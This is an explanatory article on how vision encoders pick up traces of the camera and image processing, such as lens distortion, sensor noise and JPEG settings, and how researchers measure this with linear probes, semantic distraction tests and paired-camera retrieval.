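# How vision models learn which camera took a picture, and how invariance training tries to remove it

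## How a camera marks its images, and how a vision model reads them

A digital photograph holds information about the camera that took it in its EXIF record, a block of text that the camera writes into the image file, and in its pixels. The pixels hold this information because the lens, the sensor and the camera's software all alter the picture in ways that differ between cameras. Vision models, the neural networks that recognise objects or match pictures with captions, normally receive only the pixels. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues tested 47 of these models in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) and found that many had learned to encode facts about the camera. Those facts can change which images a model treats as similar.

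A phone photograph's EXIF record might give the phone's maker and model, the exposure time, aperture, focal length, ISO setting, white-balance mode and any editing software, along with the time and often the GPS position. Cameras differ in which fields they fill in. Zheng, Shrivastava and Owens trained a model on these records for *EXIF as Language* (2023), and kept only the 44 fields that appeared in more than half of their photographs. Software can delete the record without changing any pixels. A vision model then receives exactly the same input as before, including anything in the pixels that reveals which phone took the picture.

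A trace is a pattern in the pixels from which someone can recover such a fact. Acquisition metadata covers facts set at the moment of capture, such as the camera's make and model, exposure time, aperture, ISO and focal length. Processing metadata covers what software can change afterwards, such as JPEG settings, sharpening and resizing. The two categories overlap a little in practice, since most cameras sharpen and compress their own pictures. Medical scanners count as cameras here too. A CT machine has no photographic lens, but its hardware and software also mark every image it produces.

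### Lens, colour filter and sensor

Light passes through the lens first, and less of it reaches the corners of the sensor than the centre. This darkening towards the edges (vignetting) is regular enough that manufacturers measure it in the factory and store a correction in the camera. Any error in the correction leaves the corners slightly too dark or too bright. Lenses also bend different colours by slightly different amounts, which leaves thin coloured fringes along sharp edges. Aperture and focal length determine how blurred the background is. Phones have small apertures and produce little of this blur, so many add it in software.

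Most lenses also bend the geometry of the scene. A simple formula for this radial distortion is

r′ = r(1 + k₁r²)

where r is a point's proper distance from the centre of the picture, in units that put 1 at the corner, r′ is the distance at which the lens actually places it, and k₁ is a number that describes the lens. With k₁ = −0.2, a point at r = 1 moves in to 0.8. A point halfway out, at r = 0.5, moves only to 0.475. Outer points shift proportionally more than inner ones, so a straight door frame near the edge of the picture bows outwards. EXIF records do not usually include k₁, as Zheng and colleagues point out, so in this case the pixels hold a fact about the camera that the text never did.

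A mosaic of red, green and blue filters covers the camera's sensor, so each pixel records only one of the three colours. The exact shades the filters let through depend on the sensor's make and model. The camera then estimates each pixel's two missing colour values from neighbouring pixels, which is called demosaicing. Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues note in *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021), a survey of how phone cameras work, that two thirds of the colour values in the finished picture are therefore interpolated. Because the mosaic repeats every few pixels, the interpolation leaves faint periodic patterns. Fridrich explains in *Sensor Defects in Digital Image Forensic* that cameras of the same model share these patterns, so they point to the model rather than the individual device.

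The sensor adds a trace that does belong to the individual device:

image = scene × (1 + K) + random noise

K is a grid of small fixed numbers, one for each pixel. It arises because pixels vary slightly in size and silicon when they are manufactured. When Farid (2015), in *Photo Forensics*, estimated K for his own iPhone, the values mostly lay between −0.01 and 0.01. Suppose part of the scene has a brightness of 128 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Before random noise, a pixel with K = 0.01 records 129.28 there, and one with K = −0.01 records 126.72. Each pixel's error has the same direction in every photograph the phone takes. Fridrich's figure for the typical strength of the pattern works out to about 0.7 of a level at this brightness. That is far too faint to see, but an analyst can often recover K well enough to identify the particular phone by subtracting a denoised copy from each of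 about twenty photographs and averaging what remains. The pattern disappears in completely dark areas because K is multiplied by the brightness of the scene.

Random noise changes with every shot, but the amount of noise gives clues about the camera and its settings. A phone sensor measures roughly 5 × 4 mm, about one forty-third the area of a full-size professional sensor (36 × 24 mm). It collects less light, so the phone has to amplify the signal more, which also amplifies the noise. The ISO setting controls that amplification, so a grainy picture suggests a high ISO, a small sensor or both. Heat and long exposures also add noise because they increase the charge that leaks into each pixel even without light, which can produce isolated bright dots.

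### Software inside the camera

A dedicated chip, the image signal processor, turns the sensor's output into a picture people will like. It corrects for the colour of the light by dividing each colour channel by an estimate of the illumination, and converts the sensor's own colours into standard ones. It then compresses 10 to 14 bits of brightness information into about 8, reduces noise and sharpens edges. Manufacturers order these steps differently and use different algorithms, many of them proprietary.

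Much of the visible difference between cameras comes from this stage. *Image color correction, enhancement, and editing* (2021) shows three camera models that rendered the same scenes in noticeably different colours. Delbracio and colleagues describe expert teams who tune the colour tables by eye to give a brand its look. They also report that manufacturers sometimes sell the same camera with more vivid settings in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America, and that two manufacturers can buy the same chip and tune it differently. A model that learns to tell cameras apart by colour may therefore be responding mostly to a brand's tuning or a sales region, and only slightly to the hardware.

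The software also alters the traces left by earlier steps. *Empirical Evaluation of PRNU Fingerprint Variation for Mismatched Imaging Pipelines* (2020) notes that demosaicing, denoising and tone adjustment all affect the sensor pattern that analysts find in the final image. Phones also merge several exposures into one picture. Google's HDR+, for example, combines two to eight frames. Averaging eight frames of a still scene cuts random noise to about 35% of its original strength. Where something moved between frames, HDR+ merges less, so that part of the picture can end up noisier than the rest.

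Phone makers have recently begun to put neural networks into this chain, and these can add detail that the lens never resolved. Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, from the University of Toronto and Samsung, describe the problem in *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026). Networks trained only to minimise pixel error tend to produce blurry enlargements. Developers get sharper results by also rewarding realistic-looking pictures, and the network then fills in plausible texture. This is mostly harmless, but it may not be with strong digital zoom or in very low light. In the paper's illustrations, an R and an M on a licence plate turn into an A and an N, a face acquires a different gaze and different teeth, and a QR code stops working after a network brightens the picture.

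Masud and colleagues used publicly available networks as stand-ins for the ones inside phones, so their results show what such networks can do to an image, but not how often any given phone does it. Still, texture from a neural network is a new kind of trace. It reflects the network's training data as well as the camera's optics, and a software update could change it even if the phone's hardware stays the same.

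### JPEG compression and resizing

Most cameras save their pictures as JPEG files. The format divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of stripe patterns, from broad to very fine. The strength of each pattern is a number, the coefficient, and JPEG saves space by rounding it to a multiple of some step:

stored value = step × round(coefficient ÷ step)

A coefficient of 37 becomes 40 with a step of 10, and 32 with a step of 16. Lower quality settings use larger steps, and the steps are usually largest for the finest patterns, whose loss people notice least. Many files also store colour at half the resolution of brightness. This compression leaves faint edges between blocks, smeared colour, and coefficients that cluster on multiples of the step. Saving a file twice leaves further marks. If someone saves the picture with a step of 16 and then again with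 a step of 10, the 37 becomes 32 and then 30, whereas a single save with a step of 10 would have given 40.

Resizing blends old pixels into new ones. Standard methods such as bilinear, bicubic, Lanczos and box differ slightly in how soft the result is and whether bright halos appear along edges. Websites routinely resize, sharpen and recompress uploaded photographs. So a picture taken from the web carries the website's marks as well as the camera's, and two photographs from the same phone can differ because they were posted on different websites.

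### What remains at 224 pixels

Vision models rarely take a photograph at its full size. Of the 47 that Ramos and colleagues tested, 31 accept 224 × 224 pixels, and the rest accept at most 448 × 448. Standard preparation shrinks the picture until its shorter side fits, then cuts out the central square. For a 224-pixel model, a phone photograph of 4000 × 3000 pixels shrinks by a factor of about 13 on each side, so each new pixel blends about 180 original ones.

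Traces that extend across the whole picture should survive this well. Colour, contrast, background blur and vignetting do not depend on fine detail. Shrinking also preserves radial distortion, because it keeps the picture's proportions the same. Cropping to the central square reduces the distortion, because it removes the outer parts of the picture, where distortion is strongest. In a photograph with 4:3 proportions, the corners of the central square lie at r = 0.85, and with k₁ = −0.2 the greatest displacement falls from 20% to about 14%, which is still a visible bend.

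Shrinking weakens the sensor pattern K much more. Its values are close to independent from one pixel to the next, so they largely cancel out when 180 of them are averaged, and the pattern becomes weaker by a factor of about 13. Its strength falls from 0.7 of a brightness level to about 0.05, well below the rounding of an ordinary 8-bit image. Measurements at larger sizes show the same trend. *PRNU-Bench* (Croitoru, Hondru and Ionescu, 2025) tested how often this pattern could match a photograph to the right one of 76 sensors, with five reference photographs for each sensor. Standard matching was right 59.0% of the time with images of 1400 × 1400 pixels, 41.0% at 1024 and 13.3% at 768. The paper's own neural matcher did better at 768, with 20.4%, where guessing would give 1.3%. The paper did not test sizes below 768, so the claim that almost nothing is left at 224 rests on the arithmetic and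 on the trend in these results. Fridrich lists robustness to compression and filtering among the strengths of the sensor pattern, which is compatible with these results because heavy shrinking is harsher than most processing. Shrinking should weaken fine grain and demosaicing patterns in much the same way.

Whether traces of compression and sharpening survive the model's resizing depends on the original size of the picture. When a photograph of 3000 pixels on the shorter side is shrunk to 224, an 8-pixel JPEG block becomes less than one pixel wide and the grid of blocks disappears. But many training and test images come from the web and are only a few hundred pixels across. If the shorter side is 375 pixels, the same block is still almost five pixels wide after shrinking. Ramos and colleagues ran their processing tests on existing collections of such images, chiefly ImageNet, a large set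 of photographs with category labels. With some of the models, a simple classifier could still identify which of six JPEG settings had been used with over 80% accuracy after the usual resizing, against 17% for guessing. Sharpening and the amount of earlier resizing were about as easy to recover. The result for earlier resizing is perhaps the least surprising, because a 375-pixel image that has been halved must be enlarged again to reach 224 pixels, which makes it soft.

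The blending method was the hardest to recover, though the best models still beat the 25% expected from guessing. These results show that subtle processing traces can reach a model when the original image is small, but they leave open what happens with a full-size phone photograph. Zheng and colleagues, who wanted their model to learn about cameras, avoided shrinking by training on 124-pixel patches cut from full-size photographs.

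### How an encoder turns pixels into an embedding

These models are encoders. An encoder reduces the roughly 150,000 numbers in a small colour image (224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values each) to a much shorter list, called an embedding. The 47 encoders produced embeddings of 384 to 2,048 numbers. Other software then uses the embedding instead of the image, for example to sort photographs into categories or search for similar ones. A good encoder gives similar embeddings to pictures of the same kind of thing, but this does not guarantee that an embedding contains only information about what the picture shows.

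Encoders differ in how developers train them. Supervised encoders learn to predict human-assigned category labels, such as the breed of a dog. Self-supervised encoders learn without labels. Two well-known families, DINO and MoCo, learn from cropped, recoloured or blurred copies of images, and training pushes the embeddings of copies of the same image towards each other. Vision-language encoders, such as CLIP and SigLIP, learn from images with captions. CLIP's training rewards the encoder when each image in a large batch is closer to its own caption than to any other caption in the batch. The same basic network design can be trained in any of these ways, and Ramos and colleagues tested ResNet-50 in all three versions.

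None of these training goals involves the camera. Zheng and colleagues wrote one that does, using the CLIP recipe but replacing each caption with the text of the image's EXIF record. It is puzzling that ordinary encoders pick up camera information without being trained to.

To test whether an encoder's embeddings contain information about the camera, researchers usually train a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, compute embeddings for many images whose metadata they know, and fit a simple classifier to those embeddings. To choose among nine camera makers, for example, the probe computes a total for each maker by multiplying every number in the embedding by a weight, adding up the results, and adding a constant. It then predicts the maker with the highest total. For an embedding of 768 numbers, this takes 6,912 weights and nine constants. The probe's accuracy on new images, called its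 metadata prediction, has to be compared with chance, which is 11.1% for nine equally common makers. A score well above chance shows that the information is there and easy to extract. A score at chance doesn't show that the information is absent, because a more complicated classifier might find it. Neither result shows whether the information affects anything the encoder is used for.

Nearest-neighbour classification comes closer to answering that last question. Without further training, it classifies a new image by finding the k stored images with the closest embeddings (ten, for instance) and taking a vote among their labels. Every number in the embedding counts towards the distance, so a trace matters only if it is large compared with the differences in content.

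In an invented example, an embedding has two numbers. The first describes the object and ranges from 0 to 10, and the second is +0.1 for phones and −0.1 for other cameras. A linear probe can identify the camera type perfectly from the sign of the second number, but the nearest neighbours of a mug will still be other mugs. If the second number is +20 or −20 instead, the nearest neighbours of a mug photographed with a phone will all be phone pictures, because even the most different object photographed with a phone is closer than an identical mug photographed with another camera. Real embeddings fall somewhere in between, and the linear probe and the nearest-neighbour test can give different results for how much a camera trace matters.

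### Domains, shortcuts and invariance

In the study of how models fail on unfamiliar data, a domain is a group of images with a common source. For example, chest X-rays from one hospital's scanner form one domain, and those from a different scanner at a second hospital form another. A model can do well on the first domain and badly on the second even when the patients are similar.

The traces a camera leaves in an image can become shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training images without being part of what the label means. Bird photographers, for example, tend to use long lenses, which blur the background. If most of the birds in a training set have blurred backgrounds and few other subjects do, a model can score well by treating blur as evidence of a bird. It will then make mistakes on pigeons photographed with a phone, where everything is in focus. The blur is a real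 trace of the lens, but it helps identify birds only as long as they are mostly photographed with long lenses and other subjects mostly aren't.

Many researchers would instead like an encoder to be invariant to the camera, meaning that the embedding stays the same when only the camera changes. The mug on the desk would get the same list of numbers whether the picture came from a new phone or a compact camera from 2008. Ramos and colleagues assembled 730 pairs of photos that can be used to check this directly, each showing the same scene taken once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. An encoder that returns the same list for every image is perfectly invariant but useless, so any claim to have removed camera information from an embedding also needs a measurement of how well the embedding still distinguishes a mug from a bowl.

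## Measuring what trained encoders retain about the camera

Ramos and colleagues tested their 47 encoders in two ways. They measured each encoder's metadata prediction with linear probes. They measured its semantic distraction by changing which stored images shared a new image's metadata and checking how much worse the encoder became at finding pictures of the same thing. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, formally defines both measures and gives exact figures for one network.

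The 47 encoders consist of 24 vision-language, 11 supervised and 12 self-supervised models. These groups differ in training data as well as training method. Many of the vision-language encoders learned from billions of captioned web images, while eight of the 12 self-supervised ones learned only from ImageNet's standard training set. Image size also varies within the supervised group. The four encoders with the ConvNeXt design, a modern convolutional network, take images of 384 × 384 pixels, and the other seven take 224 × 224. A difference in results between groups can therefore suggest a cause but not establish it.

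The probes covered four processing attributes and eight acquisition attributes:

| Attribute | Options | Chance | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 6 | 16.7% | quality 75, 85 or 95, with colour at full or half resolution |
| Sharpening | 3 | 33.3% | none, moderate, strong |
| Amount of resizing | 3 | 33.3% | half size, unchanged, double size |
| Interpolation method | 4 | 25% | bilinear, bicubic, Lanczos, box |
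| Camera make | 9 | 11.1% | Apple, Canon, Fujifilm, Kodak, Nikon, Olympus, Panasonic, Samsung, Sony |
| Camera model | 88 | 1.1% | mostly Canon and Nikon cameras, some iPhones, one film scanner |
| Smartphone model | 12 | 8.3% | twelve iPhones, from the 6 to the 13 Pro |
| Smartphone or other camera | 2 | 50% | five phone makers against five camera makers |
| Exposure time | 16 | 6.3% | 1/1000 to 1/30 of a second |
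| Aperture | 17 | 5.9% | f/1.8 to f/11 |
| ISO | 16 | 6.3% | 50 to 3200 |
| Focal length | 13 | 7.7% | 4 to 200 mm |

### Recovering the processing

Processing is the easier half to study because researchers can apply it themselves. Ramos and colleagues took pictures from ImageNet and from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs labelled by species. They processed each training image with one randomly chosen setting and trained a probe to predict that setting. They then processed the test images with every setting, repeated the procedure with ten random assignments, and averaged the results. Because the settings were assigned at random, a picture of a dog was no more likely to be heavily compressed than a picture of a bus, so recognising the dog didn't help the probe predict the setting.

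The changes were mild. For sharpening, the formula was

sharpened = α × original + (1 − α) × blurred copy

with α set to 1, 2 or 4. Take a pixel of brightness 130 at an edge, where the blurred copy has 120. It stays at 130 with α = 1, rises to 140 with α = 2 and reaches 160 with α = 4. In a flat area the blurred copy equals the original and nothing changes. For the interpolation test, each image grew or shrank by a random amount of up to 20%. That amount stayed the same for all four methods, so only the method could give the answer. All of this came on top of whatever compression and resizing the pictures had undergone before they entered the collections.

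Vision-language encoders scored highest, above 80% for JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing on ImageNet. The JPEG score is the most striking because that task had six options, while the other two had three. One vision-language ConvNeXt came first on all four attributes. Supervised ConvNeXts also scored highly, although they were trained only on category labels, and self-supervised encoders generally scored lowest. Embedding length doesn't explain this order. A longer embedding gives a linear probe more numbers to use, but the vision-language embeddings contain only 512 to 1,024 numbers, while several supervised and self-supervised ones contain 2,048.

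### Recovering the camera and its settings

Nobody can assign a camera label to a photograph after the fact, so the acquisition tests needed photographs with intact EXIF records, which supplied the correct answers for the probes. Ramos and colleagues searched Flickr for 2,000 to 4,000 openly licensed photographs from each month between January 2000 and August 2024. The resulting dataset, FlickrExif, has 356,459 photographs.

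People choose cameras and settings to suit their subject, which makes these tests harder to interpret. Ramos and colleagues give the example of night photographs, which often have a high ISO. A probe that only separates night from day would predict ISO better than chance, even if the embedding contained no trace of sensor noise. A wedding photographer who uploads a thousand similar pictures in a day would cause the same problem. The dataset therefore includes at most ten pictures per photographer per month. No photographer's pictures are in both the training and test sets, so a probe can't score better by recognising someone's garden or editing style.

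The team also balanced the data so that a probe could not score well by always predicting "Canon". For most attributes, they kept only values with at least 5,000 photographs, set aside 500 per value for testing, and cut the rest to the size of the smallest group. Each camera model had fewer photographs, so they used 500 per model, 400 for training and 100 for testing.

As a last safeguard, Ramos and colleagues covered most of each picture. They hid a growing central area of ImageNet images until the encoders could name the objects hardly better than by guessing, then used a similar mask on the Flickr photographs. The version they presented at the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2025 hid 90% of each image. Their corrected version hides 95% and applies the mask after the final crop. If the mask is a centred square, the visible part of a 224-pixel image is a frame less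 than three pixels wide.

The order of masking and cropping can greatly affect the results. A centred mask that hides 90% of the area covers about 95% of each side. The standard preparation for some encoders shrinks the picture to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224, or 87.5% of each side. If the mask is applied first, the crop removes everything left visible and the encoder receives a blank image. This may be why SigLIP and the self-supervised encoders recovered so little in the conference version and considerably more in the corrected one. This explanation rests only on arithmetic, but it is a good reason to use the corrected figures.

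With the 95% mask, which leaves only a strip of pixels around a blank square, probes predict the camera make with over 20% accuracy, and over 30% for some encoders. This is well above the 11.1% expected from guessing, but far too low to identify the make reliably.

A probe could also score above 20% on make without the embedding holding a separate signature for each of the nine makers. Suppose the probe could sort the makers perfectly into two groups, such as those whose pictures come mostly from phones and those whose pictures come mostly from cameras, but had to guess within each group. It would be right two times in nine, or 22%. With three perfect groups it would reach 33%. Real errors are less tidy, but a modest score for make could come largely from a coarser difference. The same applies to other attributes, such as focal length. A focal length of 4 mm is typical of a phone, so any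 trace of phones in general will help to predict it.

### Why accuracy is higher without the mask

When Ramos and colleagues did not mask the photographs, the probes recovered acquisition metadata more accurately. They suggest that information about content in the encoders' representations helped, because content and camera settings are correlated, and this is very likely part of the explanation. In *FlickrExif*, the page that accompanies the dataset, Ramos, Stojnic and colleagues advise against using the dataset for such probes without masking or a similar step.

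However, removing the mask also gives the encoder twenty times as many pixels. Some of these carry real camera traces, such as background blur or noise in a smooth patch of sky. Accuracy therefore rises both because the encoder sees more of the content and because it has better access to the traces, and comparing masked with unmasked scores can't separate the two effects.

The check on ImageNet confirmed that encoders could no longer name objects in masked photographs, but the visible border can still show a scene's overall brightness and colour, which correlate with ISO and exposure time. A night photograph, for example, still has a dark border. This problem also affects the results for make and model, though less. The mask may also lower scores, because a thin frame around a blank square is unlike anything in an encoder's training data. A low score may therefore reflect the unusual input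 rather than a lack of camera information in ordinary embeddings. Masked accuracy is good evidence that camera traces reach the embedding, but a poor estimate of how much camera information the embedding of a normal photograph contains.

The ImageNet-ES dataset avoids the link between content and settings because the same pictures were photographed under many settings. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes its validation set, for which a camera photographed 1,000 images on a screen with every combination of four ISO values, four shutter speeds and four apertures, once with the room lights on and once with them off. This makes 128,000 photographs. Each camera setting has four equally common values, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Ramos and colleagues probed these photographs without any mask and found that all three kinds of encoder scored well above chance,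 including the self-supervised ones.

They attribute the high scores to the broad range of settings, and point out that ISO runs from 200 to 12,800 in ImageNet-ES but only from 50 to 3,200 in FlickrExif. But both ranges span a factor of 64, and the spacing between values differs more. The four ISO values in ImageNet-ES are a factor of four apart, while FlickrExif has 16 values, so its neighbouring values are much harder to distinguish.

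Brightness probably helps as well. A camera on automatic keeps the picture at a normal brightness by lowering the ISO when it opens the aperture. ImageNet-ES includes every combination, so at the same shutter speed the brightest pairing of ISO and aperture gives a signal about a thousand times as strong as the darkest. Many of these pictures must be nearly black or nearly white. The results are also limited because the subject was a glowing monitor. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) contrasts this setup with a later version of the dataset that used printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. The ImageNet-ES probes show that encoders of every kind respond to large changes in exposure, but they provide little evidence about subtle traces in everyday photographs.

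### From recoverable to influential

A linear probe on the best encoders identifies the interpolation method used for resizing with accuracy well above chance, but the nearest-neighbour test shows that the method has almost no effect on which images are close together in the same encoders' embeddings.

Whether a probe finds a trace also depends on which layer it reads. Stojnić and colleagues probed a ResNet-50, which processes an image in five successive blocks. Metadata prediction was already strong after the second block and improved after the third. In the version with ordinary ImageNet training, it then fell in the deeper blocks. Early blocks respond to edges and fine texture, where compression and resizing leave traces, so they should contain this information. Users receive the output of the last block, so it is more useful to measure how much the later blocks discard.

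This network's final embedding retained some information about the camera and image processing. Probes on it reached 37.3% accuracy for JPEG compression, 63.4% for resizing, 23.8% for camera make and 11.9% for aperture, each roughly double the chance level. Testing whether a signal of that size affects recognition requires changing the metadata while holding the image content fixed.

Ramos and colleagues took photographs from FlickrExif and measured what share of each image's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera, smartphone or other. An embedding that ignored the camera would give about 50% if the two types were equally common and showed similar subjects. One large CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14@336, gave 70%, compared with about 59% for a SigLIP encoder, 58% for DINO's ResNet-50, 57% for a supervised ConvNeXt, 54% for DINOv2 and 53% for a large supervised vision transformer.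 The photographs were not masked, and phone owners may photograph different things from people who carry a separate camera, so some of the 70% could reflect similar subjects. This is a particular concern with CLIP because it is so sensitive to content.

### The semantic distraction test

The distraction test removes that ambiguity for processing metadata. It uses the nearest-neighbour classifier, with ten neighbours for ImageNet and one for iNaturalist, and works as follows:

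1. Take a test image, say a beagle, and save it with one JPEG setting, such as quality 75.
2. Divide the stored images into those of the same category (other beagles) and those of all other categories.
3. Save each group with either the test image's setting or a different one.
4. Classify the test image by its nearest neighbours, and record whether the answer is right.
5. Repeat for every test image and every pair of settings, and compare the accuracy of the different arrangements.

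The content of the pictures stays the same, and only the compression changes. A made-up calculation shows why the arrangement matters. Suppose the similarity between two embeddings is a content score, plus 0.05 if the two images share a JPEG setting. The closest stored beagle has a content score of 0.70, and the closest dog of another breed has 0.67.

| Arrangement | Beagles saved at | Other dogs saved at | Closest beagle | Closest other dog | Result |
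|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 75 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.72 | right |
| All different | 95 | 95 | 0.70 | 0.67 | right |
| Only same category matches | 75 | 95 | 0.75 | 0.67 | right |
| Only other categories match | 95 | 75 | 0.70 | 0.72 | wrong |

When all the stored images differ from the test image in the same way, they all lose the same 0.05 and their order doesn't change. Robustness research usually uses this arrangement, in which a model is trained on clean images and then tested on altered ones. Ramos and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy only slightly. Researchers who used only this arrangement could conclude that mild JPEG compression hardly matters, and miss the effect that appears when the wrong answers share the test image's setting and the right ones don't.

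That effect was large for some encoders. JPEG compression had the greatest impact, followed by sharpening and resizing. Vision-language encoders were the most sensitive, followed by supervised ConvNeXts. Self-supervised encoders were barely affected, and Ramos and colleagues suggest this may be because their training alters images heavily. They give one example query to a vision-language ConvNeXt, which was among the most affected encoders. When all images had the same compression, four of the ten nearest to the query belonged to the right category. That number rose to eight when only images in the right category shared the query's compression, and fell to two when only images in the wrong categories did.

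Stojnić and colleagues turn the comparison into a single score:

distraction = |accuracy when only the same category matches − accuracy when only other categories match|

Distraction measures the gap in accuracy between a favourable case and an unfavourable one, so an encoder that ignores the metadata scores zero. A ResNet-50 that classified 78.2% of ordinary ImageNet test images correctly by nearest neighbours had a distraction of 2.7 percentage points for JPEG compression and 4.2 for resizing. A trace that lets a probe reach twice chance accuracy can therefore have only a small effect on recognition, even in the worst arrangement. Because the score is a difference, a distraction of 4 points could mean that accuracy rises by 2 points in the favourable case and falls by 2 in the unfavourable one, or that it only falls.

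The favourable and unfavourable cases are also artificial, because building them requires knowing the right answer in advance and preparing a separate set of stored images for each test image. No real collection could be unfavourable to every test image at once, since the same stored photo of a beagle would have to differ in compression from every beagle test image, however each was compressed. Ramos and colleagues therefore included a more realistic arrangement, in which each stored image receives a random setting. Accuracy was then typically just below the level with identical settings. This result better indicates how much accuracy an encoder loses to mixed compression in an ordinary collection.

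The extreme pairings are useful because they isolate the effect of the metadata. They are artificial, but something close to them can happen to particular images. For example, a shop's catalogue pictures might all come from a studio camera, while its customers search with phone photographs in a database that also holds other customers' uploads. The picture of the correct product then has different metadata from the query, while many pictures of incorrect products have similar metadata to it.

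### The same scene with two cameras

Ramos and colleagues created nearly that situation with PairCams, a set of 730 pairs of photographs. In each pair, one photograph comes from a smartphone and the other from an older camera, both taken from the same angle, without flash, and with automatic exposure and white balance. The task is to start from one photograph and find its partner among photographs of other scenes. Recall@1 is the share of searches in which the partner ranks first.

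The search has two versions. If the query is a phone picture of a particular mug, its partner is an older camera's picture of that mug. In the easier version, the pictures of other scenes also come from older cameras, so all the candidates differ from the query in camera type. In the harder version, the other pictures come from smartphones, so only the partner differs from the query in camera type. The query and its partner are the same two files in both versions, so their similarity can't change. Any drop in recall in the harder version must come from wrong answers being more similar to the query because of the camera that took them.

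Recall was lower in the harder version for every encoder. The vision-language encoders showed the largest gaps, and one with nearly perfect recall in the easier version fell below 0.85 in the harder one. For more than 15% of its searches, it ranked a different scene from the same type of camera above the same scene from another type. The self-supervised encoders showed the smallest gaps. Stojnić and colleagues use the difference between the two recalls as the distraction score for acquisition metadata, and their ResNet-50 scored 3.5 points.

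This is the most convincing of the acquisition results, because it needs neither a mask nor a probe and the scenes are the same on both sides. But it pairs the query with unusually unhelpful competitors, so the drop to 0.85 doesn't estimate how often image search fails in general. Nearly all the smartphones also date from 2018 or later and the older cameras from 2014 or earlier, so lens, sensor, colour tuning, noise reduction and JPEG settings all change along with camera type. The test can't show which of these differences pulled the wrong pictures closer.

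The mix of devices is also narrow. The collection lists 16 cameras, but the iPhone XR took 295 of the pictures and the Canon IXY 630, a compact camera from 2014, took 285. Each accounts for about 40% of its side of the collection. The size of the gap may therefore depend heavily on how those two devices render a scene, and a set built around other cameras could produce a larger or smaller gap.

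## How labels and captions make camera traces useful to a model

Sports photographers stand far from the pitch and use long lenses, while landscape photographers usually use wide ones. Any trace of the lens will therefore help a network tell football from landscapes. Stojnić and colleagues argue that ordinary encoders learn about cameras because of correlations like this, even though nobody trains them to.

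Suppose a training set contains 100 football pictures and 100 landscapes, and the photographers used these lenses:

| | Long lens | Other lens |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 80 | 20 |
| Landscape | 20 | 80 |

A rule that labels every long-lens picture "football" and every other picture "landscape" is right for 160 of 200 pictures, or 80%, without using anything else in the picture.

Training works by lowering a number called the loss. For a classifier, the loss on one picture is usually

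loss = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A network that can detect nothing useful gives each label 50%, for an average loss of 0.69. If it can detect only the lens, it can give the likelier label 80%, and the average falls to 0.50. The formula takes no account of why a label is likely, so training strengthens weights that detect the lens just as it strengthens weights that detect a ball.

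The lens helps even if the network already recognises much of the content. Suppose the network gets 90% of the pictures right from the content alone, and its mistakes are unrelated to the lens. Using the lens as well changes none of the answers, because the content is always the stronger evidence, but it makes the probabilities more accurate and lowers the loss from 0.33 to 0.25. The lens stops helping only when the content already identifies every training picture with certainty.

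Captions have the same effect. In CLIP's loss, p is the probability that the network gives to a picture's own caption among all the captions in the batch. If the batch has 100 football captions and 100 landscape captions, detecting the lens lowers the average loss from 5.30 to 5.11, the same reduction of 0.19 as with the two labels.

### Measuring the correlation

Stojnić and colleagues measure how closely metadata and subject matter go together with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a complete one:

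V = √(χ² ÷ (n × (m − 1)))

Here n is the number of images and m is the number of rows or columns in the table, whichever is smaller. To get χ², take each cell's difference from the count expected if subject and lens were unrelated, square it, divide by the expected count, and add up the results. In the football table, the expected count is 50 for every cell and each actual count differs from it by 30. Each cell contributes 900 ÷ 50 = 18, so χ² is 72 and V = √(72 ÷ 200) = 0.6.

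In a balanced two-by-two table like this one, the accuracy of guessing from the lens alone is (1 + V) ÷ 2. A V of 0.6 gives 80%, and a V of 0.05 would give 52.5%. Larger tables have no such simple conversion.

### Correlations in ImageNet and LAION

For ImageNet, Stojnić and colleagues treated each combination of JPEG quality and colour resolution as one metadata label. They found a V of 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, the standard version with 1,000 categories, and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, a larger version with about 22,000. They call both values low and hard to interpret, and rely only on the comparison between them.

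Unless the published V values already include a correction, part of the gap between them is due to chance. V comes out above zero even when categories and metadata labels are unrelated, because categories always differ a little by chance. When there are more categories than metadata labels, these chance differences produce a V of about √((categories − 1) ÷ images). This is roughly 0.028 for ImageNet-1k, with 1.28 million training images, and 0.039 for ImageNet-21k, with about 14 million. Subtracting the square of this chance level from the square of each published value, then taking the square root, leaves about 0.038 for ImageNet-1k and 0.054 for ImageNet-21k, so ImageNet-21k still has the stronger correlation.

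The team compared finished networks of four designs, each with versions trained on either dataset. The ImageNet-21k versions consistently scored higher on both metadata prediction and semantic distraction. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for a cause, because ImageNet-21k has about eleven times as many images and far more categories, and the training recipes also differed slightly. Finer categories may require a network to use finer detail, which is also where many camera traces are.

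For captions, the team used Re-LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned web images, about 40 million of which still have EXIF tags. An automatic method grouped the captions of those 40 million images into 6,238 topics, which served as categories. Pictures with football captions tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Aperture differed between pictures of weddings and eyewear, and exposure time differed between pictures of birds and kitchens.

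### Tying JPEG settings to categories

To test whether such correlations cause sensitivity, Stojnić and colleagues created them artificially. They defined 22 JPEG settings by combining 11 quality levels between 75 and 95 with two colour resolutions, and randomly assigned one setting to each ImageNet-1k category. They then recompressed every training image, using its category's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. V equals p, so they could set the correlation anywhere from 0 to 1 while keeping the same photographs and labels.

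JPEG settings alone could never solve the task, because the 1,000 categories share only 22 settings, or about 45 categories per setting. Even at p = 100%, a network that knew only the setting would have to guess among those 45 and would be right about 2% of the time. This is still a large gain early in training, since it lowers the loss from 6.9 to 3.8 before the network has recognised any objects.

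The team trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the dataset. When p was 0, probes on the trained network predicted JPEG settings barely better than chance. As p increased, the probes became more accurate and semantic distraction increased. Weak correlations did not noticeably reduce the network's accuracy on ordinary test images, but strong ones reduced it significantly.

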